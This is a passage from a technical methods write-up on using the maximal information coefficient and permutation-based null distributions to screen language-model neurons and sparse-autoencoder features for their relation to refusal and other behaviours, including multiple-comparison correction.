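| MICe, set for the most powerful test (2015) | 0.0037 | 28 minutes |

The upper end of each range is the better guide because noisy pairs take longer, and most neurons in a screen will have little or no relation to the behaviour. The last row also applies to TICe, whose run-time is very similar.

Other groups measured similar times for the original heuristic. Chen and colleagues needed 0.52 seconds for a pair of unrelated variables with 1,000 points, and 0.15 seconds with ChiMIC. Kinney and Atwal found that, with 5,000 points, the heuristic was about 600 times slower than the nearest-neighbour estimator of mutual information. All of these figures come from computers that are now about ten years old or more. The software also differs, since the inventors ran their programs in Java, whereas MICtools uses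 the newer library minepy, whose core is written in C. The ratios between the methods are therefore probably a better guide than the absolute times. Timing a few hundred neurons on one's own machine takes minutes.

The original heuristic becomes impractical as the sample grows. At 10,000 inputs, a random pair took 59 seconds with the default settings, so one pass over the model would take 314 days. MICe with the fast setting took 0.18 seconds, which would reduce the pass to 23 hours. A screen that treats every token as a data point would need MICe even if the tokens were independent.

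Each neuron's score is separate from the others, so researchers can divide the work among as many processors as they have. According to calculations in the 2015 paper, 100 computers could find both MICe and TICe in 8.1 minutes for every pair of variables in a data set with 1,000 variables and 5,000 inputs. That data set has 499,500 pairs, slightly more than the model has neurons. One pass is therefore practical, but shuffling the data to see what scores arise by chance may require many more.

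## Yes-or-no behaviours and activations that are mostly zero

MIC was designed with continuous data in mind (Reshef et al., 2016). A label such as refusal has only two values, and some activations are exactly zero on nearly every prompt. MIC can still be computed in these cases, but with the default grid limit the result can be useless.

### Two rows and a divisor of one

Put the activation on the horizontal axis and the label on the vertical one, with 0 for "complied" and 1 for "refused". All the points then lie on two horizontal lines, and only a row boundary between the lines separates anything. The definition allows empty rows, so a grid may have three or more, but the extra rows use up cells without adding information. The best grid therefore has two rows, its divisor is $\log_2 2 = 1$, and

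$$\text{MIC} = \max_{2k < B(n)} I_k,$$

where $I_k$ is the highest naive estimate that any placement of $k$ columns gives. For a yes-or-no label, in other words, MIC is just the naive mutual information with the best-placed columns.

With continuous data, the search also often chooses a grid with just two rows or two columns. It did so in over 99% of cases when Kinney and Atwal repeated the inventors' equitability simulations. In a separate test, it did so for all 37,500 noisy lines, parabolas and sine waves, and used finer grids only for circles and checkerboards with little noise.

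The number of columns determines which shapes the score can detect. With two columns, it can detect a threshold above which the model refuses more often or less often. With three, it can also detect a neuron that is strongly positive or strongly negative on refused prompts and near zero on the rest. Each further column allows the refusal rate to change direction one more time as the activation increases. The default limit is 5 columns at 50 prompts, 7 at 100 and 31 at 1,000, so 1,000 prompts allow up to 29 changes of direction.

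The score can't show how close the model came to refusing, however many columns there are. Suppose a neuron's activation equals the probability that the model refuses, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. This is probably about as good as a refusal neuron can be. But each label is partly random, so even with unlimited data the neuron scores only $1 - \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.28$.

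Some behaviours have several unordered categories, such as the language of an answer. Numbering the categories puts them in an arbitrary order, and a grid can only merge categories with adjacent numbers. *Discovering Pair-wise Synergies in Microarray Data*, which adapts MIC to pairs of genes and a discrete outcome, avoids this by using as many outcome bins as there are classes. A neuron screen could do the same, or score each category separately against all the others.

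### The ceiling for rare behaviours

The entropy left inside the columns can't be negative, so MIC can't exceed the entropy of the label. If the model refuses a share $p$ of the prompts,

$$\text{MIC} \le H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This ceiling is 1 at a refusal rate of 50%, 0.72 at 20%, 0.29 at 5% and 0.08 at 1%. A neuron that perfectly predicts a behaviour that occurs on 5% of prompts therefore scores lower than a neuron that predicts a behaviour that occurs on 50% of prompts with 82% accuracy and equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, which scores 0.32.

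In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons related to over 100 yes-or-no properties of text. On average, 11% of the examples were positive for each programming language and 50% for a person's gender. At these rates, the highest possible MIC would be about 0.50 for a programming-language neuron and 1 for a gender neuron.

The same behaviour can also have different ceilings on different prompts. For *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) collected answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The model refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts and 1.2% of the harmless ones, which gives ceilings of 0.95 and 0.09.

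All neurons in one screen share the same label and ceiling, so the ceiling doesn't change their order. The ceiling matters when a researcher pools several behaviours in one list or applies a fixed cut-off such as 0.3, which no neuron could pass for a behaviour with a 5% rate.

Reshef and colleagues, who invented the coefficient, knowingly accepted this ceiling. They rejected dividing by entropy, which would raise every perfect predictor's score to 1, because in the two-box example the score would then jump to 0 when the smaller box empties.

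The jump is a problem, for example, when a model refuses only one of 200 prompts. Any neuron whose activations are all different then reaches the ceiling of 0.045, whether or not it is related to refusal. A narrow column can hold the refused prompt alone, and two wide columns can hold the prompts to its left and right, so every column contains only one label. With the entropy divisor, all these neurons would score 1.

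The low ceiling makes these scores look harmless, but it doesn't make them informative. If the model refused $r$ prompts, at most $2r+1$ columns are enough to separate every refusal from every other answer. Whenever the grid limit allows that many, all neurons without tied activations get exactly the same score:

| Prompts | Columns allowed with two rows | All untied neurons score the same if refusals number |
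|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 2 or fewer |
| 100 | 7 | 3 or fewer |
| 200 | 12 | 5 or fewer |
| 1,000 | 31 | 15 or fewer |

With 1,000 prompts and a refusal rate of 1.5%, the original MIC can't rank the neurons. MICe is less prone to this problem because its equally filled columns force a lone refusal to share a column with other prompts. But its definition also includes grids with more rows than columns, whose rows a yes-or-no label can't fill. Trying the program on shuffled labels first would be wise.

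The simplest repair is a lower limit. According to minepy's *Python API*, the documentation of the library that MICtools uses, a value of 4 or more for the parameter alpha sets the number of cells directly. A value of 6 is enough for a threshold or a U. (The formal definition would exclude a grid with exactly 6 cells, but minepy's *APPROX-MIC Implementation Details* explains that the library includes it.)

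Some evidence suggests that even two columns make a reasonable screen. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Density distribution of gene expression profiles*, scored simulated genes against a yes-or-no diagnosis. Each data set had six patients, six controls and 10,000 genes, of which 500 really differed between the groups. With twelve samples, the default limit allows only a two-by-two grid, but MIC ranked the genes better than chance in all 2,500 data sets.

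The top of such a list is less trustworthy than the overall ranking. There are 924 ways to choose six patients out of twelve, and an unrelated gene separates the groups perfectly in two of them, so about 21 of the 9,500 unrelated genes in each data set should score exactly 1 by chance.

A screen that looks only for thresholds may not need MIC. *McTwo*, a paper on selecting biomedical variables with MIC, reports that MIC performs slightly worse than the t-test, which compares the means of two groups. Gurnee and colleagues recommend ranking neurons by the difference in means when speed is essential. MIC is more useful when a neuron may respond at both extremes, because the two group means can then be equal.

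### Activations that are mostly zero

Some networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their nonlinear function. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a neuron outputs exactly zero whenever its input is negative. Sparse autoencoders produce many more zeros. In the form that Habibi and colleagues use, the activation of feature $i$ is

$$z_i = \text{ReLU}(h \cdot w_i + b_i),$$

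where $h$ is the model's hidden state and training sets $w_i$ and $b_i$. A second set of weights reconstructs $h$ from all the $z_i$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most features at zero, either with a penalty on the total activation, as *Latent Terms* (2026) describes, or with a fixed budget of active features.

In Habibi and colleagues' autoencoder, an average of 40 out of 12,288 features are active on each token. At that rate, an average feature would be active at the last token of fewer than one prompt in 200. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses an autoencoder with 50 active features out of 32,768. It compares two groups of answers, one of which has only 147 examples.

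Individual features vary widely around the average, however. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that many features are active frequently and that these often represent something meaningful. A screen of an autoencoder will therefore include some features that behave like ordinary neurons and many that are almost always silent. There can be as many features to screen as neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses 425,984 features across the 26 layers of one model.

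MIC can't separate prompts with the same activation, so minepy puts all the zeros in one column and can divide only the active prompts between columns. For example, suppose the model refused half of 200 prompts and a feature is active on 10 of the 200, with a different activation on each. The limit allows 12 columns, which is enough for one column of zeros and one for each active prompt.

Suppose first that the model refused all 10 active prompts. The column of zeros then holds 90 refused prompts and 100 others, so its entropy is 0.998 bits. The column of active prompts has zero entropy, so the score is $1 - 0.95 \times 0.998 = 0.052$. If the feature were unrelated to refusal, all 10 active prompts would be refused about once in 1,300 times, so this result is a fairly strong sign of a relationship.

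Now suppose the feature is unrelated to refusal, and the model refused 5 of the feature's 10 active prompts. The column of zeros is evenly split between refusals and non-refusals, so its entropy is 1 bit. Each active prompt still has its own column, so the active prompts leave no uncertainty. The score is $1 - 0.95 \times 1 = 0.050$.

| Active prompts that the model refused | Score with 12 columns allowed | Score with one active and one inactive column |
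|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.050 | 0 |

The default grid limit almost erases the difference between the two features. Features with different numbers of zeros also have different null distributions.

Neurons in many language models have a milder version of the problem. Gurnee and colleagues' models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, which turns strongly negative inputs into many outputs close to zero. These outputs aren't tied, and MIC uses only their order, so the difference between −0.0001 and −0.0002 can matter as much as the difference between 1 and 2. The search can place many columns among the near-zero outputs and fit the labels there. Their order is probably mostly noise, since Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest activations with little effect on prediction. Setting very small activations to zero before scoring would remove that order,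 although the cut-off is a judgement call.

### Graded scores, balanced prompts and separate tests

A researcher can replace the yes-or-no label with a number that measures how likely the model is to refuse. Habibi and colleagues use the log-probability that the answer begins with "I can't". Because each prompt then has its own value, the row boundary can move and the ceiling rises to 1. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses the log-odds that the first token is typical of a refusal, on the grounds that this captures changes too small to alter the refusal rate.

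The log-probability of "I can't" may not measure refusal well. The phrase covers about 88% of the refusals in Habibi and colleagues' data, but on a balanced sample, a randomly chosen refused prompt had a higher log-probability than a randomly chosen prompt the model complied with only 76% of the time. A neuron that tracked this log-probability perfectly would therefore still be a mediocre predictor of refusal.

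Because MIC uses only the order of the prompts, the probability, log-probability and log-odds of the same set of words give identical results. The choice of words does affect the results. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses a list of refusal tokens and a list of compliance tokens such as "Sure" and "Here", but one of its refusal tokens is "I", which could also begin "I'd be happy to help". Adding up the probabilities of whole phrases favours short ones, so *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares languages by dividing each phrase's log-probability by its number of tokens and keeping the highest result.

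A graded score doesn't raise every neuron's MIC, and for a rare behaviour it can change which neurons the screen finds. Suppose the model refuses 5% of prompts, and a neuron separates these from the rest but is unrelated to the score within either group. Its MIC is still 0.29, as in the two-box example, while neurons that follow the score across all the prompts can reach 1. The model answers most of those prompts, so the top of the list may consist of neurons that distinguish slightly sensitive topics from entirely innocent ones.

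Balanced sampling keeps the yes-or-no label and makes half the sampled prompts refusals, so the ceiling is 1. For example, a typical neuron might be active on 80% of refused prompts and 10% of the others. On a grid with one column for active and one for inactive, it scores 0.40 when half the prompts are refusals and 0.02 when 1% are. Dividing each score by its ceiling would leave the first at 0.40 and raise the second only to 0.24.

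Balancing discards data, so 10,000 prompts with a 1% refusal rate leave a balanced sample of only 200. It can also change what the screen measures. If nearly all the refused prompts are harmful and the others are harmless, the screen will find neurons that detect harm, whether or not they have anything to do with refusing. Habibi and colleagues avoid this in one of their samples by using only harmful prompts and dropping refused ones until 3,986 prompts remained, half refused and half not. This is probably the best starting point for refusal, provided there are enough harmful prompts of both kinds.

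Neither a graded score nor balanced sampling solves the problem of the ten active prompts, whose labels were already balanced. For sparse features it is better to separate whether the feature is active from how active it is. Let $A$ record whether feature $X$ is active, and let $q$ be the share of prompts on which it is. Since $X$ is always zero when inactive,

$$I(X;Y) = I(A;Y) + q\,I(X;Y \mid \text{active}).$$

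For the feature whose 10 active prompts were all refused, all of the 0.052 comes from $I(A;Y)$. For the unrelated feature, $I(A;Y)$ is zero, and the 0.050 comes entirely from fitting the active prompts one by one.

The term $I(A;Y)$ can be computed from a two-by-two table, without a search over grids. Other researchers already use similar scores. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) measures the mutual information between class labels and whether a neuron in a spiking network fires, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) selects refusal features by how much their firing rates differ between two sets of prompts. Neither score uses activation strength, so both would miss a feature that is active on every prompt but more strongly on refused ones.

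MIC can be used for activation strength on the active prompts alone, if there are enough of them. With 10 active prompts, the default limit is 3.98 cells, too few for a two-by-two grid, although minepy never sets the limit below 4. A grid with three columns becomes possible at 20 active prompts. A feature that is active on 5% of prompts needs 400 prompts to reach 20 active ones, and a feature with the average activity in Habibi and colleagues' autoencoder would need about 6,100.

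## What scores appear when there is no relationship

The sparse feature that had nothing to do with refusal still scored 0.050. Unrelated data almost always score above zero, because mutual information can't be negative. When the counts in a grid are uneven by chance, the score rises regardless of the direction of the unevenness, so the errors never cancel. A researcher therefore can't interpret a MIC of 0.15 without knowing what unrelated data of the same kind would have scored.

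### The naive estimate on a fixed grid

If the model refused 50 of 100 prompts, as before, and a neuron unrelated to refusal has a high activation on 50 of the 100, each cell of the two-by-two table should contain about 25 prompts. But 28 refusals and 22 compliances among the high activations would be quite ordinary. That table has 0.010 bits of mutual information, as does the table with 22 refusals and 28 compliances.

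For a grid with $k$ columns and $\ell$ rows, there is a simple approximation to these chance scores. If the variables are unrelated and the naive estimate is $\hat I$ bits, then

$$2n \ln 2 \cdot \hat I \;\approx\; \chi^2_{(k-1)(\ell-1)},$$

where the right-hand side is a chi-square distribution with $(k-1)(\ell-1)$ degrees of freedom. The average of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so the average chance score is

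$$\frac{(k-1)(\ell-1)}{2n \ln 2}.$$

When there is no relationship, the mutual information estimated from 100 prompts averages about 0.007 bits on a two-by-two grid. It averages about 0.043 bits on a grid with two rows and seven columns, the largest the default limit allows for a yes-or-no label. A neuron that predicted refusal with 62% accuracy would get about the same score as this larger grid if the data were unlimited.

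The approximation assumes that the researcher drew the grid before seeing the data and that the cells aren't nearly empty. It also shows why the grid limit matters so much:

| Prompts | Columns allowed with two rows | Average chance score with that many columns | Average chance score with three columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.058 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 7 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| 400 | 18 | 0.031 | 0.0036 |
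| 1,000 | 31 | 0.022 | 0.0014 |
| 5,000 | 82 | 0.012 | 0.0003 |

Under the default limit, increasing the sample from 100 prompts to 1,000 only halves the chance score, because the limit allows more columns as the sample grows. With three columns, which are enough to capture a U-shaped relationship, the same increase reduces the chance score to a tenth.

### What the search over grids adds

These averages are for a single grid chosen in advance. Kinney and Atwal describe MIC as a naive estimate whose bins depend on the data. It therefore takes the highest of a set of scores that are already too high.

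With six prompts, three of them refused, we can calculate the effect exactly. Suppose we sort the prompts by activation and allow one column boundary. If the neuron is unrelated to refusal, the 20 possible orders of refused and answered prompts are equally likely.

| Order of the six prompts | Number of orders | Score with the boundary in the middle | Score with the best boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
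| All refusals at one end | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two prompts with the same label at one end or both | 10 | 0.082 | 0.459 |
| Any other order | 8 | 0.082 | 0.191 |
| Average | | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Choosing the boundary after seeing the labels more than doubles the average, although there are only five boundaries to choose from.

Six prompts is an extreme case. For large samples, statisticians have worked out the same problem under the name of maximally selected chi-square statistics. Suppose the label is yes or no, there are two columns, and the boundary may go anywhere that leaves at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the prompts on each side. For each boundary, let $z^2 = 2n\ln 2\cdot\hat I$. The probability that the best boundary takes $|z|$ above some value $b$ is then approximately

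$$\varphi(b)\left[\left(b-\frac{1}{b}\right)\ln\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{4}{b}\right],$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The formula is accurate when the probability is small.

The 5% threshold for $z^2$ is 3.84 when the boundary is fixed in advance. When the researcher searches for the best boundary with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a threshold of about 9.3. With 100 prompts, a neuron then has to score 0.067 bits instead of 0.028 to pass. If the researcher searched but kept the old threshold, nearly half of unrelated neurons would pass in a large sample.

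MIC searches much more widely than this. It places many boundaries at once, can put them close to the ends, and for continuous data also moves the boundaries on the other axis. No simple formula covers such a search, so people estimate its chance scores by simulation. Chen and colleagues ran the original heuristic on 500 pairs of independent variables with 400 points each, and the average MIC was 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.017. With 400 points, the highest average that any fixed grid within the limit can reach is 0.031, for two rows and 18 columns, so the search multiplied the chance score by about five.

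In the original 2011 paper, Reshef and colleagues reported a different MIC for random data, 0.18, in a table comparing several statistics. The main text doesn't give the table's sample size, but it can be estimated from the nearest-neighbour estimator's scores for a noiseless line, which are 3.89 in the table and 3.65 in the text for 250 points. For a noiseless line this estimator grows as the natural logarithm of $n$, so a difference of 0.24 means the table used about 1.27 times as many points, probably about 320.

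If the random row also had about 320 points, its score of 0.18 is a little high but not unusual. Chen and colleagues' average of 0.15 was for 400 points, and chance scores should be slightly higher in a smaller sample. A neuron screen with a different number of prompts needs its own baseline, which takes minutes to compute from a few hundred simulated pairs of unrelated variables at that sample size.

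### Getting an honest p-value

To find out whether a score is higher than chance would produce, the researcher has to repeat the whole procedure on unrelated data. The usual way is to shuffle the behaviour variable across prompts, which breaks any link with the activations, and then run the program again, including its search over grids. After $R$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{R + 1}.$$

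The added 1s count the real data as one more possible arrangement. With them, an unrelated neuron has at most a 5% chance of getting p ≤ 0.05, however few shuffles are used. A small $R$ only limits how low the p-value can go. With 100 shuffles, it can't go below 1/101, or about 0.0099.

Applying the chi-square formula to the cells of the highest-scoring grid is a mistake, because it ignores the search that selected that grid. Suppose that in the six-prompt example the two lowest activations both belong to refused prompts, and the score is 0.459. If the boundary had been fixed in advance after the second prompt, 8 of the 20 orders would score at least as high, so p would be 0.4. But because the search can place the boundary elsewhere, 12 of the 20 orders score at least 0.459 with their best boundary, so the correct p-value is 0.6.

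Choices made outside the program must also be repeated on every shuffle. A researcher who computes a neuron's mean, maximum and last-token activation, and keeps whichever gives the highest MIC, must also calculate the MIC for all three on each shuffle and keep the highest.

Reshef and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that MIC had less power than some other tests, but correctly pointed out that this doesn't affect the false positive rate if the cut-offs come from the scores of unrelated data. Maximising over grids leaves the test valid but makes it less sensitive, because a neuron with a real link to behaviour has to score higher than the best grid does by chance, not just higher than an average one.

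### One table for every neuron

With 1,000 inputs and the fast setting for MICe, shuffling each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B separately 1,000 times would take one processor about 91 days.

One set of simulations can usually serve every neuron, because MIC uses only the order of the points on each axis. If there are no ties and the variables are unrelated, every pairing of their ranks is equally likely, whatever the two distributions look like. Luedtke and Tran (2013), in *The Generalized Mean Information Coefficient*, note that the significance cut-offs can therefore be computed in advance for each sample size and grid limit. A million simulated pairs take less than five hours at the same speed, and the resulting table gives a p-value for every neuron in the model. Any screen of this size needs a strict threshold, and sharing one table makes it practical to run the many simulations that very small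 p-values require.

Each statistic needs its own null distribution. Luedtke and Tran studied a family of scores related to MIC, with a setting that changes the weight given to complex grids, and they warn that the null distribution for one setting can't be used to judge significance under another. The same simulated data can be used for every statistic, so one run over the simulated pairs can fill the null tables for both MICe and TICe.

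MIC's inventors published tables of p-values for the original statistic on their website. A short R script, *fetch MIC pval tables*, downloads them and labels each by sample size. The tables are a useful check, but they don't apply to MICe or to a different grid limit. Albanese and colleagues avoid this limitation in MICtools by building the null distribution from permutations of the user's own data.

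### Labels and ties

With a yes-or-no label, all the refused prompts share one value, and chance determines their positions when the prompts are sorted by activation. The null distribution therefore depends on the number of refusals as well as the number of prompts. All neurons in a screen are tested against the same label, so one table is still enough if their activations are untied, but the researcher has to make a new table for each behaviour.

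In the rare-behaviour case, where the model refused five of 200 prompts, the default limit gives the same score to every neuron whose activations have no ties. Shuffling the refusal labels always gives that score too, so each of these neurons has a p-value of 1. This is correct because the scores contain no information about which neurons matter. A table for 200 untied continuous values does not apply here.

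Tied activations are a bigger problem, because each pattern of ties has its own null distribution. In the earlier example, a feature was active on 10 of 200 prompts, and the model refused half of the 200. The score was 0.052 if the model refused all 10 active prompts and 0.050 if it refused five. When we shuffle the labels and keep the activations as they are, every score falls in the range from 0.050 to 0.052, and only shuffles in which the active prompts are all refused or all answered reach 0.052. That happens about once in 650 shuffles, so a score of 0.052 has a p-value of about 0.0015, even though it is only slightly above the minimum.

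A table made for untied activations would make the same feature look unremarkable, because an untied neuron can easily score more than 0.052 by chance with 12 columns. With the correct null distribution, a permutation test can recover a signal that is barely visible in the raw score.

Sparse-autoencoder features therefore need one table for each number of active prompts, assuming that the active values are all different. A few hundred tables will normally cover a screen, since many features share a count. Simon and Tibshirani followed the same principle in *Comment on 'Detecting Novel Associations In Large Data Sets'*. They set their cut-offs by simulating independent data "with the appropriate marginals", meaning that each variable on its own had the right distribution.

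It is better to keep the ties and make the extra tables than to break the ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the activations. With noise, one table would be enough, and the p-values would still be valid because the noise is independent of the label. But the search could then split the former zeros into different columns and fit the labels there, which would raise chance scores and make real sparse features harder to find.

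### What each null distribution tests

Shuffling is one way of producing unrelated data, and it isn't always the right one. The choice determines what a small p-value means.

| Source of the unrelated data | What stays the same | What a small p-value is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled across prompts | The values of each variable | Activation and behaviour are related, if the prompts are independent |
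| Labels shifted along a sequence or shuffled in blocks | Also the dependence between neighbouring observations | They are related beyond what slow or clustered variation would produce |
| The same network with random weights | The prompts, the labels and the architecture | The relationship is stronger than an untrained network gives |

None of these tests shows that the neuron causes the behaviour. If most of the refused prompts are harmful, a neuron that only detects harm should pass an ordinary shuffle test, because its activation is related to refusal. To test whether a neuron is related to refusal among prompts of the same kind, one can shuffle the labels separately within the harmful and the harmless prompts. The general table then no longer applies, because the null distribution depends on how each neuron's activations differ between the two groups. Screening only the harmful prompts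 is simpler.

### Shifts and block shuffles

Ordinary shuffling is valid only if any observation could have had any other's label. This isn't true when neighbouring observations resemble each other, as tokens from one prompt do. Shuffling tokens individually breaks up long runs of similar values, which can match by chance, so the shuffled scores are too low and the real scores can look significant even when there is no relationship.

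Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with living neurons. In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters and presented a tool that uses mutual information to screen every recorded neuron against every measured behaviour. They recorded 16 mice exploring a box, in 64 sessions of about ten minutes, using a method that makes active neurons glow. The glow takes a second or two to fade, and the animal's position and speed also change gradually, so consecutive measurements are far from independent. Counting each neuron once per session, there were 30,105 neurons and 17 behavioural variables, which gives about 512,000 pairs, slightly more than the number of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

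INTENSE calculates mutual information from correlations instead of using MIC. It first converts ranks to a normal distribution, and it adds squared terms so that it can find U shapes and peaks. Because the glow lags behind the neuron's activity, the program tries 17 or 25 delays between −2 and +2 seconds and keeps the one with the highest mutual information, so its score is a maximum, as MIC's is.

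The null distribution comes from shifting the behaviour in time relative to the neuron, with the end of the recording wrapped round to the beginning. This preserves each variable's slow rhythm and removes only the alignment between them. A pair must first score higher than it does under 100 random shifts. Pairs that pass are then tested against every distinct shift of the recording (between about 2,400 and 3,600). At most four shifted scores may match or exceed the real one, and a p-value from a curve fitted to the shifted scores must be below 0.001.

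Some textbook tests, including the chi-square test for mutual information on a grid, treat every measurement as independent. In simulated recordings where 5% of the pairs were truly related, on average only 6–13% of the pairs these tests detected were real, which is barely better than picking pairs at random. By comparison, when signals were strong and reliable, 99% of INTENSE's detections were real for continuous variables and 92% for yes-or-no ones.

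Pospelov and colleagues point out a flaw in their own p-value. The program chooses the best delay for the real data but doesn't repeat that choice for the shifted data. To see how much this matters, they ran the whole procedure on three kinds of data in which no relationship could exist. At a threshold of p < 0.001, about one pair in 1,000 should pass by chance.

| Data without a real relationship | False pairs per 1,000, delay fixed at zero | False pairs per 1,000, best delay | Best delay and at least 0.04 bits above chance |
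|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour shifted by 25–75% of the session | 1.4 | 5.1 | 0.45 |
| One mouse's neurons with another mouse's behaviour | 1.8 | 6.4 | 0.60 |
| Simulated neurons with no link to behaviour | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

Searching over delays multiplied the false pairs by about four. The factor is much smaller than the number of delays because neighbouring delays give nearly the same score. Even so, at 5.1 false pairs per 1,000, the experiment would have produced about 2,600 instead of the expected 500.

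The remedy was a minimum effect size, which required a pair to have at least 0.04 bits more than the average of its shifted scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23. This brought the overall rate below one per 1,000, though the rates for position and direction were still above that level in at least one of the three conditions. An estimated 2–3% of the 9,598 pairs that passed were false. The minimum also excludes real relationships that are weak. Repeating the search on every shift would correct the p-value itself. A MIC screen does this automatically if the researcher reruns the whole program on each shift, because the program includes the search over grids.

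The fitted curve may not carry over to MIC either. Pospelov and colleagues use it because a ten-minute recording doesn't have enough distinct shifts to measure very small p-values directly. They chose a gamma distribution, which suits ordinary mutual information because it includes the chi-square as a special case. At the value that 1% of the shifts exceeded, the fitted curve typically gave a probability of 1.1% for mutual information, but 2.7% for the absolute correlation. MIC is the highest of many grid scores, which doesn't follow a chi-square distribution either, so anyone extrapolating its null distribution this way should first run the same check.

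For language models, the right way to shuffle labels depends on where the behaviour varies. If each label applies to a whole response, the researcher should shuffle labels between prompts, so that all the tokens of a prompt still share one label. In the earlier example of ten long prompts, a perfect separation then can't get a p-value below 1 in 126, or about 0.008, however many tokens there are. For sentences in matched pairs, as in the verb-agreement tasks, the researcher can preserve the matching by swapping the two labels within randomly chosen pairs.

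Circular shifts are for behaviours that change from token to token within long texts, such as how uncertain the model is about the next word. They rely on the start of a text behaving like the middle. This is doubtful for a transformer, because the first tokens have little or no context, so dropping them before shifting would be sensible. A short text allows few shifts, but shifting many texts independently gives plenty of combinations.

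All of these null distributions depend on how each neuron's activations vary within a text, so the single table for the whole model no longer works. This is a strong practical reason to reduce each neuron's activations to one number per prompt if the behaviour allows it.

### The same network with random weights

A neuron can pass even the most careful shuffle test because of a real relationship that training did not create. A network with random weights still computes some function of its input, so if refused prompts contain different words from answered ones, many of its neurons will respond differently to them.

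*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this the basis of a general test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested thousands of regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that many interpretability methods find convincing explanations even in networks with random weights, a problem that such a correction wouldn't solve.

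The test applies the same method to many randomised copies of the network. It then uses the p-value formula above, with the results from the randomised copies in place of the shuffled scores. The lowest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

In the main demonstration, the experimenters ran 1,000 film reviews, labelled positive or negative, through BERT, an older language model from Google. For each layer, they averaged the activations over each review and trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the label from them. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. They then repeated this with 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. No layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend.

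The trained models did better in the other two experiments. When the probes had to identify parts of speech in 500 sentences, only the middle layers of BERT beat the random copies. For Pythia-160m, a small open model, the task was to predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The experimenters kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors with which the model represents its input tokens, and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

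The test measures how much the trained model adds, so these results don't show that the trained layers lack the information. As the paper explains for parts of speech, much of the information is present in the words and survives random layers. The sentiment result also depends on the method, since a probe can combine hundreds of weak signals from a layer, while a neuron screen scores one neuron at a time. A probe might therefore do well on a random network in which no single neuron has a high MIC.

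This test needs two changes to work in a neuron screen. First, the labels have to come from the trained model, because a randomised model produces gibberish and can't refuse anything. The random copies only supply activations for the same prompts. Second, the comparison has to be between whole screens, for example the highest MIC in each layer or the number of neurons above a cut-off, because neuron 512 in a random copy has no connection to neuron 512 in the trained model. If the trained model has 3,000 neurons above the cut-off and the random copies have about 2,800 each, the trained model's list mostly reflects the wording of the prompts.

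A neuron on that list may still affect whether the trained model refuses, even if a neuron with random weights would have tracked the same words equally well. Neurons that fail the random-weights test are therefore still worth testing with an intervention, though the failure is a reason to be careful in describing what the screen found.

The compute required is moderate because no training is needed. Twenty random copies of an 8-billion-parameter model need 20 extra sets of forward passes, plus about 44 hours on one processor to compute MICe at 1,000 inputs with the fast setting. The paper also suggests alternatives that need less compute, including randomising a single block of layers, using a partly trained checkpoint, and rotating the activations at random.

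A random rotation replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer, without changing the information in the layer. If the mixtures score as high as the original neurons, the behaviour is related to the layer's activity in general, and the screen gives no reason to single out the top-ranked neurons.

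## Correcting for hundreds of thousands of comparisons

A shuffle test gives each of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons its own p-value, so a threshold of p < 0.05 would let thousands of unrelated neurons onto the list. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this on a small scale. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and correlated the sentiment label with the main directions of variation in each layer. Some of the correlations had p < 0.05, although the network was untrained. According to the paper, they should disappear after correction for the number of tests.

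A correction lowers the p-value threshold for significance, so with a given number of prompts, a neuron's relationship with the behaviour has to be stronger to be detected.

### How high a neuron has to score

A researcher who screens 458,752 neurons and wants at most a 5% chance of any false positive can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Each neuron then needs p ≤ 0.05/458,752, or about $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$.

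The chi-square approximation converts this into bits. For a two-by-two grid drawn in advance, there is one degree of freedom, and chance exceeds 28.2 with that probability. Dividing by $2n \ln 2$ gives 0.20 bits for 100 prompts and 0.020 for 1,000. Larger grids have more degrees of freedom and higher thresholds:

| Grid with two rows, drawn in advance | Bits needed with 100 prompts | Bits needed with 1,000 prompts |
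|---|---|---|
| Two columns | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Three columns | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| Most columns the default limit allows (7 and 31) | 0.31 | 0.064 |

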